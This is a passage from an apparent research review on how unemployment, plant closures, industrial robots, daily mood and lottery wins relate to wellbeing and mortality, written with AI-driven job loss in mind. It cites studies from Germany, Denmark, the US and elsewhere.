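Studies may disagree about scarring partly because they define it differently. Eberl and colleagues traced most of the lasting harm to repeated unemployment, since people who have lost one job are more likely to lose another. The scar from a first job loss is large if a second loss counts as its consequence, but may almost disappear if the second counts as a separate event. Clark and colleagues, using the same German panel, found that layoffs reduced life satisfaction in the year they happened and the year before, but not for long afterwards. They followed each person only up to any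 second layoff and counted later spells of unemployment separately, which excluded the repeated unemployment that Eberl and colleagues say causes most of the scarring.

Repeated job loss would be a particular danger if AI kept shrinking the occupations that displaced workers moved into. Eberl advises avoiding unemployment where possible by subsidising shorter hours during a downturn, and otherwise helping people find jobs that will last, even if the search takes longer.

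Unemployment may lower life satisfaction even after people retire. UCD's *New work on scarring effects on unemployment in Europe* describes a study of Europeans over 50 in which each past six-month spell of unemployment predicted lower life satisfaction. Past unemployment did not predict depression once the researchers allowed for people's other characteristics. The study compares people with different careers, so some of the difference in life satisfaction may reflect whatever led to those careers. *Looking back in anger?* reports that in Germany the loss persisted into retirement for people whose unemployment had been involuntary, but it found no such loss among those who had initiated or influenced their unemployment.

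### Men and women

Most of this research finds that unemployment harms men's wellbeing more than women's. Gedikli and colleagues estimate the loss at 0.72 SD for men and 0.48 SD for women, or 0.65 and 0.48 when they exclude the less reliable estimates. The estimates for both sexes exceed their overall average of 0.32 SD because only some studies report men and women separately, and those studies happen to have larger effects. The gap between men and women is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

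The German panel suggests a reason. At the same income, women out of the labour force were about as satisfied as women with jobs, with a gap of only 0.02 points, compared with 0.23 points among men. In West Germany between 1984 and 2003, a woman without a job could be a homemaker, which was a respected role, while a man of working age had few such roles. Chan and colleagues cite another German study, by Knabe, Schöb and Weimann, in which living with a partner made the fall in life satisfaction larger for men and smaller for women. A partner's company should help both sexes, so this result points to the expectation that husbands provide for their families.

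If expectations are the cause, the difference should shrink as more women come to regard a job as part of who they are. There is some weak evidence for this. After setting aside one very large study, Gedikli and colleagues found a larger loss from unemployment in countries with more equality between the sexes (0.49 SD) than in less equal ones (0.23 SD), the opposite of what they had predicted. But the relationship was not significant when they used each country's inequality score instead of dividing countries into two groups.

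Occupation matters as well as sex. Paul and Moser found that manual workers suffered more from unemployment than office workers did.

### When other people are out of work too

Gedikli and colleagues also examined the influence of norms by comparing countries on an index of how strongly people expect others to work. Unemployment lowered wellbeing by 0.22 SD in the countries with strong norms (Germany, Portugal, Sweden and Switzerland) and by 0.20 SD in those with weaker ones, including Britain, France and the United States. When they dropped the same large study as before, the figure for the strong-norm countries rose to 1.25 SD. But that estimate comes from six samples with widely varying results, and the index had no significant relationship with the harm from unemployment. Chan and colleagues cite this work as showing that the norm to work was "significantly correlated" with that harm,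 which overstates the results.

Comparisons within countries provide better evidence. Clark found that unemployment hurts British men less when people around them are also out of work. *Unemployment as a Social Norm in Germany* reports a similar pattern for German men but not for women. These studies followed individuals over time, so the pattern does not merely reflect some regions being happier than others.

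However, *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (McKee-Ryan and colleagues, 2005), a large meta-analysis, found that the unemployment rate made no difference to how much unemployment harmed mental health. Neither did the generosity of benefits, although Paul and Moser later found more harm in countries that protect the unemployed poorly. Gedikli and colleagues point out that McKee-Ryan's team had few studies for these comparisons, so they could have missed a real effect. Another possible explanation is that people compare themselves with their partner and neighbours and pay little attention to the national rate.

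Clark also concluded from the British data that high unemployment can outlast the recession that caused it, which economists call hysteresis. If being unemployed hurts less where many others are unemployed, people there have less reason to search hard for work. A norm to work might weaken in this way, but the same process could leave some towns permanently poorer than the rest of the country.

Chan and colleagues cite two papers, by Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2010) and by Borra and Gómez-García, in which employed people's wellbeing was sometimes lower when more of those around them were out of work. They might fear for their own jobs, feel guilty about those who lost theirs, or stay in jobs they dislike because they can't find others. But some become more satisfied with their jobs when they compare themselves with the unemployed. The effect is more direct within families. Hurd and colleagues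 found that a change in one spouse's employment affected the other's wellbeing.

So a smaller gap between the employed and the unemployed can come with lower average wellbeing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that where almost everyone has work, employed people rate their lives at 7.5 and unemployed people at 6.5, and that each percentage point on the local unemployment rate lowers the first figure by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02. At 5% unemployment the ratings are 7.4 and 6.6, and the average across both groups is 7.36. At 25% the gap has closed, because unemployed people rate their lives higher than before and employed people, who are still the majority, rate theirs lower. Both groups are now at 7.0, so the average has fallen.

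## Factory closures, mass layoffs and industrial robots

Factory closures offer a better test of what losing a job does to people than panel surveys do, and researchers have studied them since the 1930s. More recently, researchers have compared whole districts by how many robots their industries installed.

### Marienthal

Marienthal, a village of about 1,500 people near Vienna, depended on a textile factory that closed in 1929. Jahoda was part of a team led by Paul Lazarsfeld that worked there from November 1931 to May 1932, according to *The Marienthal Study*, the University of Graz's history of the project. In *Marienthal* (1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel counted 367 of the 478 families as unemployed. These families' income averaged about a quarter of normal wages, and relief payments shrank and eventually stopped as people remained out of work.

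The researchers did not want people to feel watched, so they came as helpers. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) describes how they took notes while handing out clothes, running a sewing class and offering medical advice. They also checked what people told them. If a mother's list of meals seemed too meager, the doctor scolded her for underfeeding her children, and she would defend herself by explaining what they really ate. Migrant Knowledge (2020) reports that by the end the team had records on every family, 62 life histories and time sheets from 80 people.

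The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' serious newspaper fell by 60%, although it cost the unemployed very little, while subscriptions to a lighter, more expensive paper fell by only 27%. Most clubs lost members, but the cremation society grew by 19%, because membership spared families the cost of a funeral.

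Men and women used their time differently. The researchers watched the main street from a hidden window and saw 46 of 68 men stop at least twice as they walked down it, compared with 5 of 32 women. On the time sheets, men could name only a few events between getting up and going to bed, and one wrote of his late morning, "in the meantime midday comes around". Women were busy all day running their homes. They still wanted to go back to the factory, though factory work had meant doing housework late into the night, and several said money was not the only reason.

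Of 100 needy families, the team judged 16 "unbroken", 48 "resigned", 11 "in despair" and 25 "apathetic". Resigned families had stopped making plans but still kept house and cared for their children, while apathetic families no longer did even that. For the whole village, the book estimates that 70% of families were resigned and only 7% were in despair or apathetic. Lazarsfeld's article puts the share in despair or apathetic at 39% of the population, which seems to be roughly the figure for the needy families. Quoting it as the figure for the whole village makes conditions there sound much worse than the book does.

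Families' attitudes closely followed their income. Unbroken families had 34 schillings a month per adult (counting each child as a fraction of an adult), resigned families 30, those in despair 25 and apathetic ones 19. Demoralised people might earn less, but that explains little of the poverty among the 33 poorest families. Of these, 12 could not claim relief because they were foreigners, 9 were ineligible for other reasons and 7 were simply large. The husband's behaviour had caused the poverty in only the other five. This fits Fryer's view that poverty causes much of the harm of unemployment, although Jahoda later based her theory of latent benefits on the same village.

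A study of one village in a depression can't show which cause mattered most, because the villagers lost their wages, their occupation and the centre of their social life all at once, and no jobs were available nearby. The team had library, shop and club records from before the closure, but no earlier measure of people's attitudes or how they spent their days, and no comparison village. The closest thing to a comparison was a set of Christmas wish lists from the local schools, in which Marienthal's children asked for presents worth 1.5 schillings on average and children from less affected villages asked for presents worth 4. About 60 people had emigrated since 1930, probably including some of the most energetic, and Lazarsfeld later admitted that the team's sampling was probably never very good.

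In *Resiliency or Resignation*, the historian Clavey (2019) argues that later readers have overlooked the political origins of the Marienthal study. The researchers were close to Vienna's Social Democrats, but their politics probably did not produce the main result, because many Marxists of the time expected mass unemployment to cause revolt and the team found apathy. In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated a job guarantee run there ninety years later.

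### Why a closure is better evidence than a dismissal

An employer that dismisses only some of its workers may choose those who are often ill or have started drinking, and their later health would probably have been worse than average anyway. When a whole plant closes, healthy and sick workers lose their jobs together, so researchers can compare them with similar workers whose plants stayed open and treat the difference as the effect of the closure. Mass layoffs provide weaker evidence because the firm still chooses who goes.

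Studies of closures can still be biased, because failing plants may employ older or less healthy people and the best workers may leave before the plant closes. In *Employment and well being after plant closure*, Oesch and colleagues (2023) studied workers from five Swiss factories, a mostly male group they described as a convenience sample. Results also depend on the state of the labour market. The Swiss labour market was growing at the time, so these workers had far better prospects than the people of Marienthal.

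### Deaths after closures in Denmark

Studying rare outcomes such as death requires very large samples, which Denmark has because its registers link each resident's job, employer, hospital stays and cause of death. In *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, Browning and Heinesen (2011) used these registers to study closures of private single-plant firms between 1986 and 2002. They included only men aged 20 to 60 who worked full-time, had been with the firm for at least a year and had not been unemployed three or four years earlier. They compared 33,070 men who lost their jobs (the displaced) with 629,902 records of men whose plants were not shrinking.

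The two groups differed at the start. Displaced men were more often employed at young or small plants, for example, and in areas with high unemployment. For each year the economists estimated the probability p that a man with given characteristics was working at a plant about to close, using 56 variables such as age, education, wages, industry and earlier hospital stays. They then gave each man in the comparison group a weight:

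weight = p / (1 − p)

A man in the comparison group with p = 0.20 counts as a quarter of a person, and one with p = 0.02 as about a fiftieth, so men who resemble the displaced count for more. After weighting, the two groups had almost identical averages on every variable. They also matched on past suicide attempts and traffic accidents, which the economists had not used to calculate the weights. Before weighting, displaced men were 54% more likely to die within four years, compared with 36% after weighting, so about a third of the original gap came from differences that existed before the job losses.

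The table gives deaths per 1,000 men from the start of the year of closure.

| Period | Displaced men | Comparison men | Extra deaths | Increase in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of closure | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 84% |
| First 4 years | 13.7 | 10.1 | 3.6 | 36% |
| First 10 years | 40.2 | 34.2 | 6.0 | 17% |
| First 20 years | 116.7 | 105.6 | 11.1 | 10% |

The increase in risk is largest at first, when men of this age normally have a low risk of death. The number of extra deaths keeps growing and reaches about one for every 90 displaced men after 20 years. The closures therefore did more than hasten the deaths of men who were already very ill, because in that case the gap would have closed within a few years.

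Heart and circulatory diseases caused more than half of the extra deaths in the first four years, and deaths from them were 139% higher in the year of closure. The risk of suicide was about four times as high that year, but this estimate is based on 15 deaths, and the true ratio could plausibly be as low as 1.6 or as high as 11. Over 20 years the economists found no clear effect on suicide. Hospital stays for alcohol-related illness were 70% higher in the year of closure and 23% higher over 20 years. Stays for mental illness were 61% higher in the year of closure and 20% higher over 20 years. Cancer deaths did not change significantly. Job loss should hardly affect them in the short run, so this suggests that the weighting worked.

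Hospital stays for heart disease and stroke did not rise, even though deaths did. Browning and Heinesen suggest that stress may have made these illnesses more severe in men who would have had them anyway, and many victims die before they reach a hospital.

These figures measure the effect of losing a job, not of being unemployed, because the displaced group includes men who quickly found new work. They don't cover women, or men with unstable careers.

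### Other countries

Studies elsewhere also find that the harm is greatest at the start, but they differ on how long it lasts. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) studied Pennsylvania men who lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s after years with the same employer. Their death rates were 50 to 100% higher than expected in the year after the layoff, and still 10 to 15% higher 20 years later. If that increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would be expected to die 1 to 1.5 years earlier.

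*Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2015) covered older men in the Netherlands whose firms closed suddenly. Their chance of dying within five years rose by 0.6 percentage points, partly through stress and changes in lifestyle. The estimate accounts for death rates at each firm in the preceding four years, so it doesn't merely reflect unhealthy workplaces.

Browning and Heinesen contrast their Danish results with Swedish research on closures in 1987 and 1988, which found that mortality among men was higher for four years but not after that. Swedish women's overall death rate did not rise, although suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled in both sexes. The Danish study had a much larger sample, so it could detect smaller long-term effects.

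### Whether safety nets reduce the harm

If lost income causes much of the harm from job loss, countries that replace more of it should see less harm. Riumallo-Herl and colleagues compared people aged 50 to 64 in the United States and 13 European countries. After job loss from a firm closure, depressive symptoms rose by 28% in the United States and 8% in Europe, according to the review *Austerity and health*. Another review, *Wealth and depression*, reports that in the same study Americans with little or no wealth suffered significantly more than those with savings, while wealth made no significant difference in Europe. This would fit with European benefits protecting people as savings do in America. But the two places differ in other ways. For example, many Americans lose their health insurance with their job.

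The American estimate is also disputed. *Preventing depression in high-income countries* (2025) lists a study by Salm that followed 6,867 older Americans from 1994 to 2002 and found no link between losing a job in a business closure and depressive symptoms.

Comparisons between American states avoid some of these differences, because states set their own unemployment benefits and change them over time. Using data from 1968 to 2008, Cylus, Glymour and Avendano found in *Do Generous Unemployment Benefit Programs Reduce Suicide?* (2014) that suicide rose less with unemployment where benefits were more generous, though the difference was small. In *Health Effects of Unemployment Benefit Program Generosity* (2015), they found that unemployed men were more likely to report poor health, but less so in states with higher benefits. They estimated that raising benefits by 63% would offset the whole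 effect. States that raise benefits may also improve health care or other services, which would make the benefits look more effective than they are.

Denmark supports unemployed people far more generously than Pennsylvania did, yet the rise in men's mortality was about the same in both places. Generous benefits did not prevent the extra deaths, although the comparison could miss a moderate effect because the two studies covered different kinds of workers. Chan and colleagues conclude that help should come quickly because the harm begins at once, and the high death rate in the first year supports this.

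### Industrial robots

Researchers who study automation through workplace surveys usually interview employees after the technology arrives, so they miss people who have lost their jobs or left, as Rohenkohl and Clarke (2023) point out in *What do we know about automation at work and workers' wellbeing?* Comparing whole districts avoids this problem because the data include everyone who still lives there.

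Most such studies borrow a method from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose *Robots and Jobs* (2020) measured how exposed each American district was to industrial robots. These are programmable machines that weld, paint, lift or assemble. A simplified version of the measure is

exposure of a district = sum over industries of (share of the district's workers in the industry × new robots per 1,000 workers in that industry)

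Suppose car plants employ 10% of a district's workers and the car industry nationally adds 20 robots per 1,000 workers. The district's exposure to robots through the car industry is 2 robots per 1,000 workers. An American industry might buy robots because it is already in trouble, so the economists used robot purchases by the same industries in Europe to isolate the purchases driven by better technology. They found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of adults with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%.

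O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) applied the method to deaths between 1993 and 2007 in *Death by Robots?* Among people aged 45 to 54, one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with about 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 men and nearly 4 more per 100,000 women. Drug overdoses, suicide, murder and heart disease all contributed, though the pattern varied by age and sex. The researchers attributed about 12% of the growth in overdose deaths among working-age adults to automation. The effect on middle-aged men was weaker in states with more generous safety nets.

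Robots also made work safer. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, found that a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to robots reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 American workers. But districts with more exposure also had more mental health problems and more deaths linked to drugs and alcohol. In Marienthal, decades earlier, the local doctor thought that adults' health had likewise improved at first, once they stopped breathing factory dust.

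In Germany, the same team followed individual workers and found that exposure to robots reduced the physical strain of their jobs by about 4% and disability by about 5%, with no significant effect on mental health or life satisfaction. Job losses probably explain much of the difference from America. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that German robots replaced factory jobs but that new service jobs made up for them, and that many factory workers stayed with their employers in different roles. Robots therefore seem to harm mental health most where they put people out of work. But this comparison covers only two countries, studied with different methods, and Gunadi and Ryu (2021) found that low-skilled people in America reported better health in places with more robots.

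These findings all concern machines that took over physical work in factories, and may have little bearing on AI tools in offices, whose users have mostly kept their jobs.

### Lost income, lost role and a declining town

These designs measure the combined effect of several harms. A worker whose factory closes loses pay, an occupation and colleagues, and may also see shops shut and neighbours move away.

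The effect of the town is the easiest to separate. Browning and Heinesen compared displaced men with men in areas of similar unemployment, so their estimates mostly leave out harm that affects everyone in a declining place. The robot studies include this harm, and their results imply that it matters, because deaths among people who lost jobs can hardly account for all the extra deaths. One robot per 1,000 workers eliminated about 200 jobs per 100,000 adults. If all 8 extra deaths a year were among 200 men who had lost jobs, 4% of those men would die each year because of the job loss, more than twenty times the excess in Denmark even in the worst year. Even if middle-aged men lost jobs at several times the average rate, the implied excess would still be higher than Denmark's. So either automation also harms people who keep their jobs, or the method still picks up some other problem in those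 districts.

Browning and Heinesen found that losing a job raised mortality more where local unemployment was high. Yet Clark found that unemployed people's life satisfaction falls less when many others around them are out of work. The difference may arise because having jobless neighbours reduces the shame of unemployment without making it easier to find a job or pay the rent.

The effect of losing income is harder to isolate from that of being out of work. In Pennsylvania, workers who lost more of their earnings also had larger increases in mortality, but they were probably out of work for longer too. A Belgian panel study listed in *Preventing depression in high-income countries* comes closer to separating the two effects. It followed 11,909 adults from 1992 to 1999 and found that becoming poorer or coming under financial strain was associated with more depression, while becoming unemployed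 was not.

The women of Marienthal give the best clue in these studies to the effect of losing the role itself. They still had full days and clear duties, but they missed the factory and the company of the people there. But they had also lost their wages. None of the closure studies followed people who lost their jobs but kept their full pay for good, so these studies can't show how much of the harm would remain under shared abundance.

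## Records of how people feel hour by hour

Hourly records of people's feelings show more about ordinary days with and without a job than death registers and yearly interviews do. Researchers who keep such records have found that paid work is one of the least pleasant things people do. Several have also found that unemployed people's days are about as pleasant as those of people with jobs, which is hard to reconcile with how badly unemployed people rate their lives.

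### Two ways of recording a day

In experience sampling, a phone or other device signals people at random moments, and they record right away what they are doing, whom they are with and how they feel. This leaves them little time to forget, or to reason about how their job ought to make them feel. But the signals interrupt people, who may ignore them when busy or upset, so the data may miss the worst moments.

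The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues developed the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people rate each episode of the previous day, as a cheaper substitute. People list all the episodes before they learn that they must rate them, because knowing this earlier might influence which ones they listed. Researchers can then calculate how good the day was:

D = h(1)·r(1) + h(2)·r(2) + h(3)·r(3) + …

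Here h is the share of waking time that an activity took up and r is its rating. The formula assumes that enough hours of mild pleasure can make up for an hour of despair.

*Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day* (Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues, 2009) uses three methods to rate how people feel during an episode of their day. Net affect is the average score for positive feelings, such as "happy", minus the average score for negative ones, such as "stressed". The U-index is the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is negative. For episode satisfaction, people give the whole episode one score from 0 to 10, so they decide for themselves how much each feeling counts. Net affect and the U-index depend on which emotions are on the questionnaire. If it asked about feeling "ecstatic" instead of "happy", people would give lower scores, and more of their time would count as unpleasant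 even though they felt the same.

### How people feel at work

In *Are You Happy While You Work?*, Bryson and MacKerron (2013) describe an early study in which Kahneman and colleagues (2004) asked 909 employed women to reconstruct a working day. Of the day's activities, work ranked second lowest for positive feelings, just above commuting, and highest for negative feelings. The women rated time with their boss especially low and time with colleagues much higher.

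Bryson and MacKerron's own data came from Mappiness, an app that signalled British users at random moments. Users moved a slider to show how happy and how relaxed they felt, then chose what they were doing from 40 options. The table draws on 1.3 million answers from 20,946 people with jobs. It shows how much each activity raised or lowered the same person's scores, in points out of 100.

| Activity | Happy | Relaxed |
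|---|---|---|
| Intimacy, making love | +14.2 | +12.3 |
| Theatre, dance or concert | +9.3 | +5.6 |
| Sport and exercise | +8.1 | +2.3 |
| Talking and socialising | +6.4 | +5.2 |
| Watching television | +2.6 | +5.2 |
| Housework | −0.7 | −2.8 |
| Travelling and commuting | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| Caring for an adult | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Working | −5.4 | −9.3 |
| Sick in bed | −20.4 | −14.5 |

People were less happy while working than during any other activity except being ill in bed. But they were not miserable at work. Their happiness averaged about 61 when they were working and 69 when they were not, without allowing for anything else they were doing at the time.

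The effect of work on happiness depended heavily on the circumstances. Compared with being at home alone and not working, working alone at home lowered happiness by 2.9 points and working alone at a workplace lowered it by 6.5. Working while chatting was about as pleasant as not working. When Bryson and MacKerron compared moments at which people felt equally relaxed, work lowered happiness by only 0.8 points, which suggests that people dislike work mostly because of the strain. This evidence is imperfect, because someone in a bad mood will probably give low scores for both happiness and relaxation.

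Mappiness users were younger and much richer than the British population. Bryson and MacKerron expect that a more typical group, with worse jobs, would like work even less. But in their data, work lowered happiness less among users in the two poorest income groups than among those with middle incomes, which gives some reason to doubt this.

### Absorbed, but wanting to be elsewhere

Work compares better with leisure on flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for being so absorbed in a demanding task that one loses track of time. In *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989) signalled 78 workers for a week and counted them as in flow when both the challenge they faced and the skill they were using were high. The great majority of flow occurred at work, yet people wished they were doing something else more often at work than during leisure.

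Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre suggested that people say they want to escape work because it is conventional to say so. They also suggested that many people can't organise their free time well enough to become absorbed in anything, and watch television instead. Jahoda similarly claimed that most people need a timetable set by others.

A simpler explanation is that absorption and happiness are different things. For *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life*, Engeser and Baumann (2014) signalled 100 employees seven times a day for a week and asked about flow directly, on a scale from 1 to 7. Flow averaged 5.28 at work and 5.20 in active leisure such as sport, reading and seeing friends, while happiness averaged 4.92 and 5.45. During television and rest, flow averaged 4.33, much lower than at work, but happiness was higher, at 5.24. Creative hobbies such as gardening, music and painting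 were rated higher than work on both flow and happiness, though they made up only 2% of the moments sampled.

The small difference in flow between work and active leisure disappeared once Engeser and Baumann controlled for how much people felt was at stake. Higher stakes went with more flow at work but not in active leisure. So if people lost the stakes of a job, raising the stakes of their hobbies might not make up for the lost flow. Most of the participants were office workers and researchers, whose jobs may be more absorbing than most.

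People often become absorbed outside work, too. Isham, Cumming and colleagues (2025), in *Where do people experience flow in the 21st century?*, asked 4,000 British adults what they had been doing when they felt absorbed in the past year. Work, sport and reading were the most common answers, but free-time activities made up about two-thirds of all mentions.

### Why unemployed people's days can be just as pleasant

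Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman spends 8 hours a day at work, which she rates 3.5, and has 8 free hours, which she rates 4.5. Her day averages 4.0. Her unemployed neighbour rates his 16 free hours 4.0, so his average is the same. He enjoys his free time less than she enjoys hers, but he has no working hours to pull down his average.

Knabe and colleagues found this pattern in Germany in 2008, when they asked 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg to reconstruct a day. The table gives the average episode satisfaction (0 to 10) and average time (hours and minutes) for each activity.

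| Activity | Rating, employed | Rating, unemployed | Time, employed | Time, unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialising | 8.55 | 8.27 | 0:53 | 1:42 |
| Reading, radio, music | 8.28 | 7.36 | 0:36 | 0:38 |
| Eating | 8.14 | 7.22 | 1:32 | 1:48 |
| Watching television | 7.29 | 6.92 | 1:38 | 2:37 |
| Childcare | 7.14 | 7.85 | 0:20 | 0:40 |
| Working | 6.69 | – | 5:57 | 0:00 |
| Housework | 6.45 | 6.40 | 1:05 | 2:13 |
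| Looking for a job | 5.76 | 4.86 | 0:01 | 0:34 |

Unemployed people rated almost every activity except childcare lower than employed people did. But over the whole day, net affect averaged 4.24 for the unemployed and 4.23 for the employed. The unemployed spent 17% of their time in an unpleasant state and the employed 15%, a difference that could easily be chance. Life satisfaction differed far more, at 4.6 for the unemployed and 7.1 for the employed.

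To see how the two patterns combined, the team calculated how employed people would feel if they kept their timetables but enjoyed each activity outside work only as much as unemployed people did. Their net affect would fall by 0.45 points, but the different way unemployed people spent their time made up for all of that loss. Episode satisfaction would fall by 0.26 points, and the different use of time made up for only about a quarter of that. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but this measure provides weaker evidence that the two groups' days were equally pleasant.

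The unemployed people managed this on an average household income of €888 a month, against €2,974 for the employed. But only 15% of the unemployed people approached agreed to take part, and they may have been more cheerful than the rest. They had all been unemployed for at least a year, so the German study may have missed the worst period. In Denmark, Browning and Heinesen found that the risk of death rose most in the year of a plant closure.

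### Evidence that unemployed people feel worse

*Time Use, Emotional Well-Being, and Unemployment* (Krueger and Mueller, 2012) compared unemployed and employed Americans in a national survey that asked them to rate, from 0 to 6, how they felt during three random episodes of the previous day. The unemployed were sadder, averaging 1.12 compared with 0.63 for the employed, and in more pain, averaging 1.36 compared with 0.76. They were also less tired, and the two groups were about equally happy and stressed.

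They also followed 4,465 unemployed people in New Jersey through weekly online interviews, beginning in late 2009. The 271 who took full-time jobs during the study rated their sadness 0.61 points lower than in their own earlier answers. Their sadness showed no clear trend over the next 15 weeks, so the improvement was probably more than a few days of relief. This is better evidence than the German study, which compared different people, but it covers few job finders in one state during a deep slump. People who found work so quickly in a slump may also have had better jobs or better prospects than others would.

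Krueger and Mueller suggest that Knabe and colleagues found no difference because their questionnaire did not ask about sadness or pain. Hoang and Knabe (2021), in *Replication*, reanalysed the American survey to find out why Krueger and Mueller and another team had drawn different conclusions from it. The results depended heavily on whom the researchers counted as employed or unemployed and which emotions they included. The unemployed seemed sadder and in more pain, but the other emotions did not show the same pattern. Selection may explain part of the extra pain, since people in poor health find it harder to get and keep jobs.

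British diaries support the German result. In a national survey in 2014–15, people rated how much they enjoyed everything they did on one weekday and one weekend day, and unemployed people enjoyed their days more on average than employed people did. But the survey included only 123 unemployed people, and a question about enjoyment may miss sadness. Unemployment probably makes people sadder, but the evidence doesn't show that it makes the average day less enjoyable.

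### Which measure should count

In Germany, data on life satisfaction and records of how people feel during the day lead to opposite conclusions about whether having a job is good for people. One reason to trust the daily records is what Kahneman called the focusing illusion. A question about life as a whole makes people think about things they seldom consider otherwise, including whether they have a job, and so exaggerates the importance of those things. Hoang and Knabe write for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that most unemployed people seem able to enjoy their days, but that when asked to reflect on their lives, they remember their situation "and suffer".

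On this view, a government that relied on life satisfaction might push people into dull jobs that did little to improve how they felt from day to day. Krueger and Mueller's results count against this, because the people who found full-time jobs in New Jersey were less sad, and the share who said they were satisfied with their lives also rose by 25 percentage points.

The case for measuring life satisfaction is that people want more from life than pleasant hours. Knabe and colleagues conclude that the unemployed adapted by filling their days with things they liked but still believed they should have a job. That unmet goal is real even when they aren't thinking about it. Hourly ratings of purpose don't capture the loss either, because a man may find cooking for his children meaningful and still think that his life has gone wrong. In Krueger and Mueller's national data, the unemployed rated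 their activities about as meaningful as the employed did (4.34 against 4.37 out of 6).

How much weight each measure deserves therefore depends partly on whether the goal of having a job is worth keeping. If people want a job only because everyone around them does, as the norm theory says, their life satisfaction could recover in a society that expected fewer people to work. But if they want to contribute to others and have no other way to do it, their low scores reflect a need that free time and money would not meet.

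Chan and colleagues infer from the German result that people who lose their jobs to AI might feel no worse from day to day, while their life satisfaction and health suffer. The sadness in the American data makes it less certain that they would feel no worse from day to day.

### Weekends and other people's free time

People with jobs feel much better on weekends than unemployed people do. In the German study, the unemployed had slightly higher net affect on weekdays (4.14 against 4.00), but the employed had much higher net affect on Sundays (5.58 against 4.68). The study did not cover Saturdays. If Saturdays were like Sundays, the average over a full week would be about 4.45 for the employed and 4.29 for the unemployed, so leaving Saturdays out would have made unemployment look slightly better than it was.

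People may enjoy weekends partly because their friends and families are free too. Bryson and MacKerron found that being with friends raised happiness by 8.2 points compared with being alone, and that work lowered happiness by 7.8 points at weekends instead of 5.4. Unemployed people are also free on weekday mornings, when most possible companions are at work. This could partly explain the lower ratings they gave their free time.

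The direct evidence for this is mixed. In Germany, unemployed people also felt better on Sundays, but the difference could be due to chance. In Britain, unemployed people enjoyed weekdays and weekends about equally. The German unemployed also spent almost twice as long socialising as people with jobs. Chan and colleagues cite research suggesting that unemployed people mix largely with others who are out of work, which would give them company on weekdays. Shared leisure also can't explain most of the clash with life satisfaction, because the gap in life satisfaction between people with and without jobs was many times larger than any gap in how they felt over an average day.

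Krueger and Mueller offer three other reasons why the unemployed were sadder in their free time. The unemployed have less money to spend on it, they have more time to dwell on their situation, and each extra hour of leisure may be less enjoyable than the one before. A secure income for everyone would remove the lack of money and much of the worry. More free time for everyone would make company easier to find, but it would not stop people from tiring of leisure. No study of hourly mood has yet separated these causes, so it is unclear how much of the sadness would remain with these changes.

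## Lottery wins and cash payments with no work attached

A layoff takes away both a person's job and their wage, but a lottery win or an unconditional cash payment changes only the money. Researchers can use these payments to measure the effect of money alone on wellbeing and see whether people give up work when they need their wages less.

### Why a lottery is nearly an experiment

The draw decides who wins a lottery, so a winner's good health or cheerful temperament can't explain the win. But chance does not decide who plays or how many tickets they buy, and someone with ten tickets is ten times as likely to win as someone with one. Researchers therefore try to compare players who held the same number of tickets in the same draw. Within each such group,

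effect of $100,000 = (winners' average score − other players' average score) ÷ (winners' average prize − other players' average prize, in units of $100,000)

As an invented example, suppose the winners in one group received $400,000 on average, the other players received nothing, and ten years later the winners rate their lives 0.2 points higher out of 10. The effect of $100,000 is then 0.2 ÷ 4, or 0.05 points. Averaging these effects over many groups gives the overall estimate.

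The result strictly applies only to people who play lotteries. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) point out that players may be richer and more willing to take risks than the people a guaranteed income would be for. Large prizes are also rare, so some studies include few winners. Winners also usually get the money all at once and have to decide how to make it last.

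### Whether winners stop working

The best-known evidence comes from surveys of lottery winners. Chan and colleagues report that 85% to 89% of winners kept working in several American and Swedish studies. The average prize, in 2026 dollars, ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one of the American ones. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or their jobs were rewarding, and older winners were more likely to retire. The winners had actually received the money, whereas people polled about a guaranteed income are predicting what they would do.

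The surveys have no comparison group, so they can't show how many of the winners who stopped working would have done so anyway. They also count a winner who halves their hours as still working. Some Swedish winners took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others worked shorter hours.

Winners in the American study with the $7.2 million average seem to have been much more likely to stop working when the prize was enormous. Those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, so if they made up 85% of the winners, the rest must have won about $18 million on average. The $400,000 average prize in Sweden would provide only about $13,000 a year over 30 years, so many of those winners probably still needed a wage.

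Studies that use official earnings records are more reliable, because they compare winners with other players and don't depend on who answers a questionnaire. Vivalt and colleagues summarise two of these studies, one of Swedish players (Cesarini and colleagues, 2017) and one of Americans (Golosov and colleagues, 2023). In both, winners earned less after their win. In Sweden, about 40% of the fall in work over five years came from people leaving employment and the rest from people working less. In the United States, leaving accounted for about half, and for more among low-income households. The fall was also larger in the United States.

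According to Chan and colleagues, lottery winners give up earnings worth about 11% of their prize over their lifetimes by working less. For a $400,000 prize, that is $44,000, which is less than a year's pay for a typical full-time American worker. The simplest version of the theory that work is a cost correctly predicts that winners will work less, but most cut back much less than they could afford to.

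### Whether winners feel better

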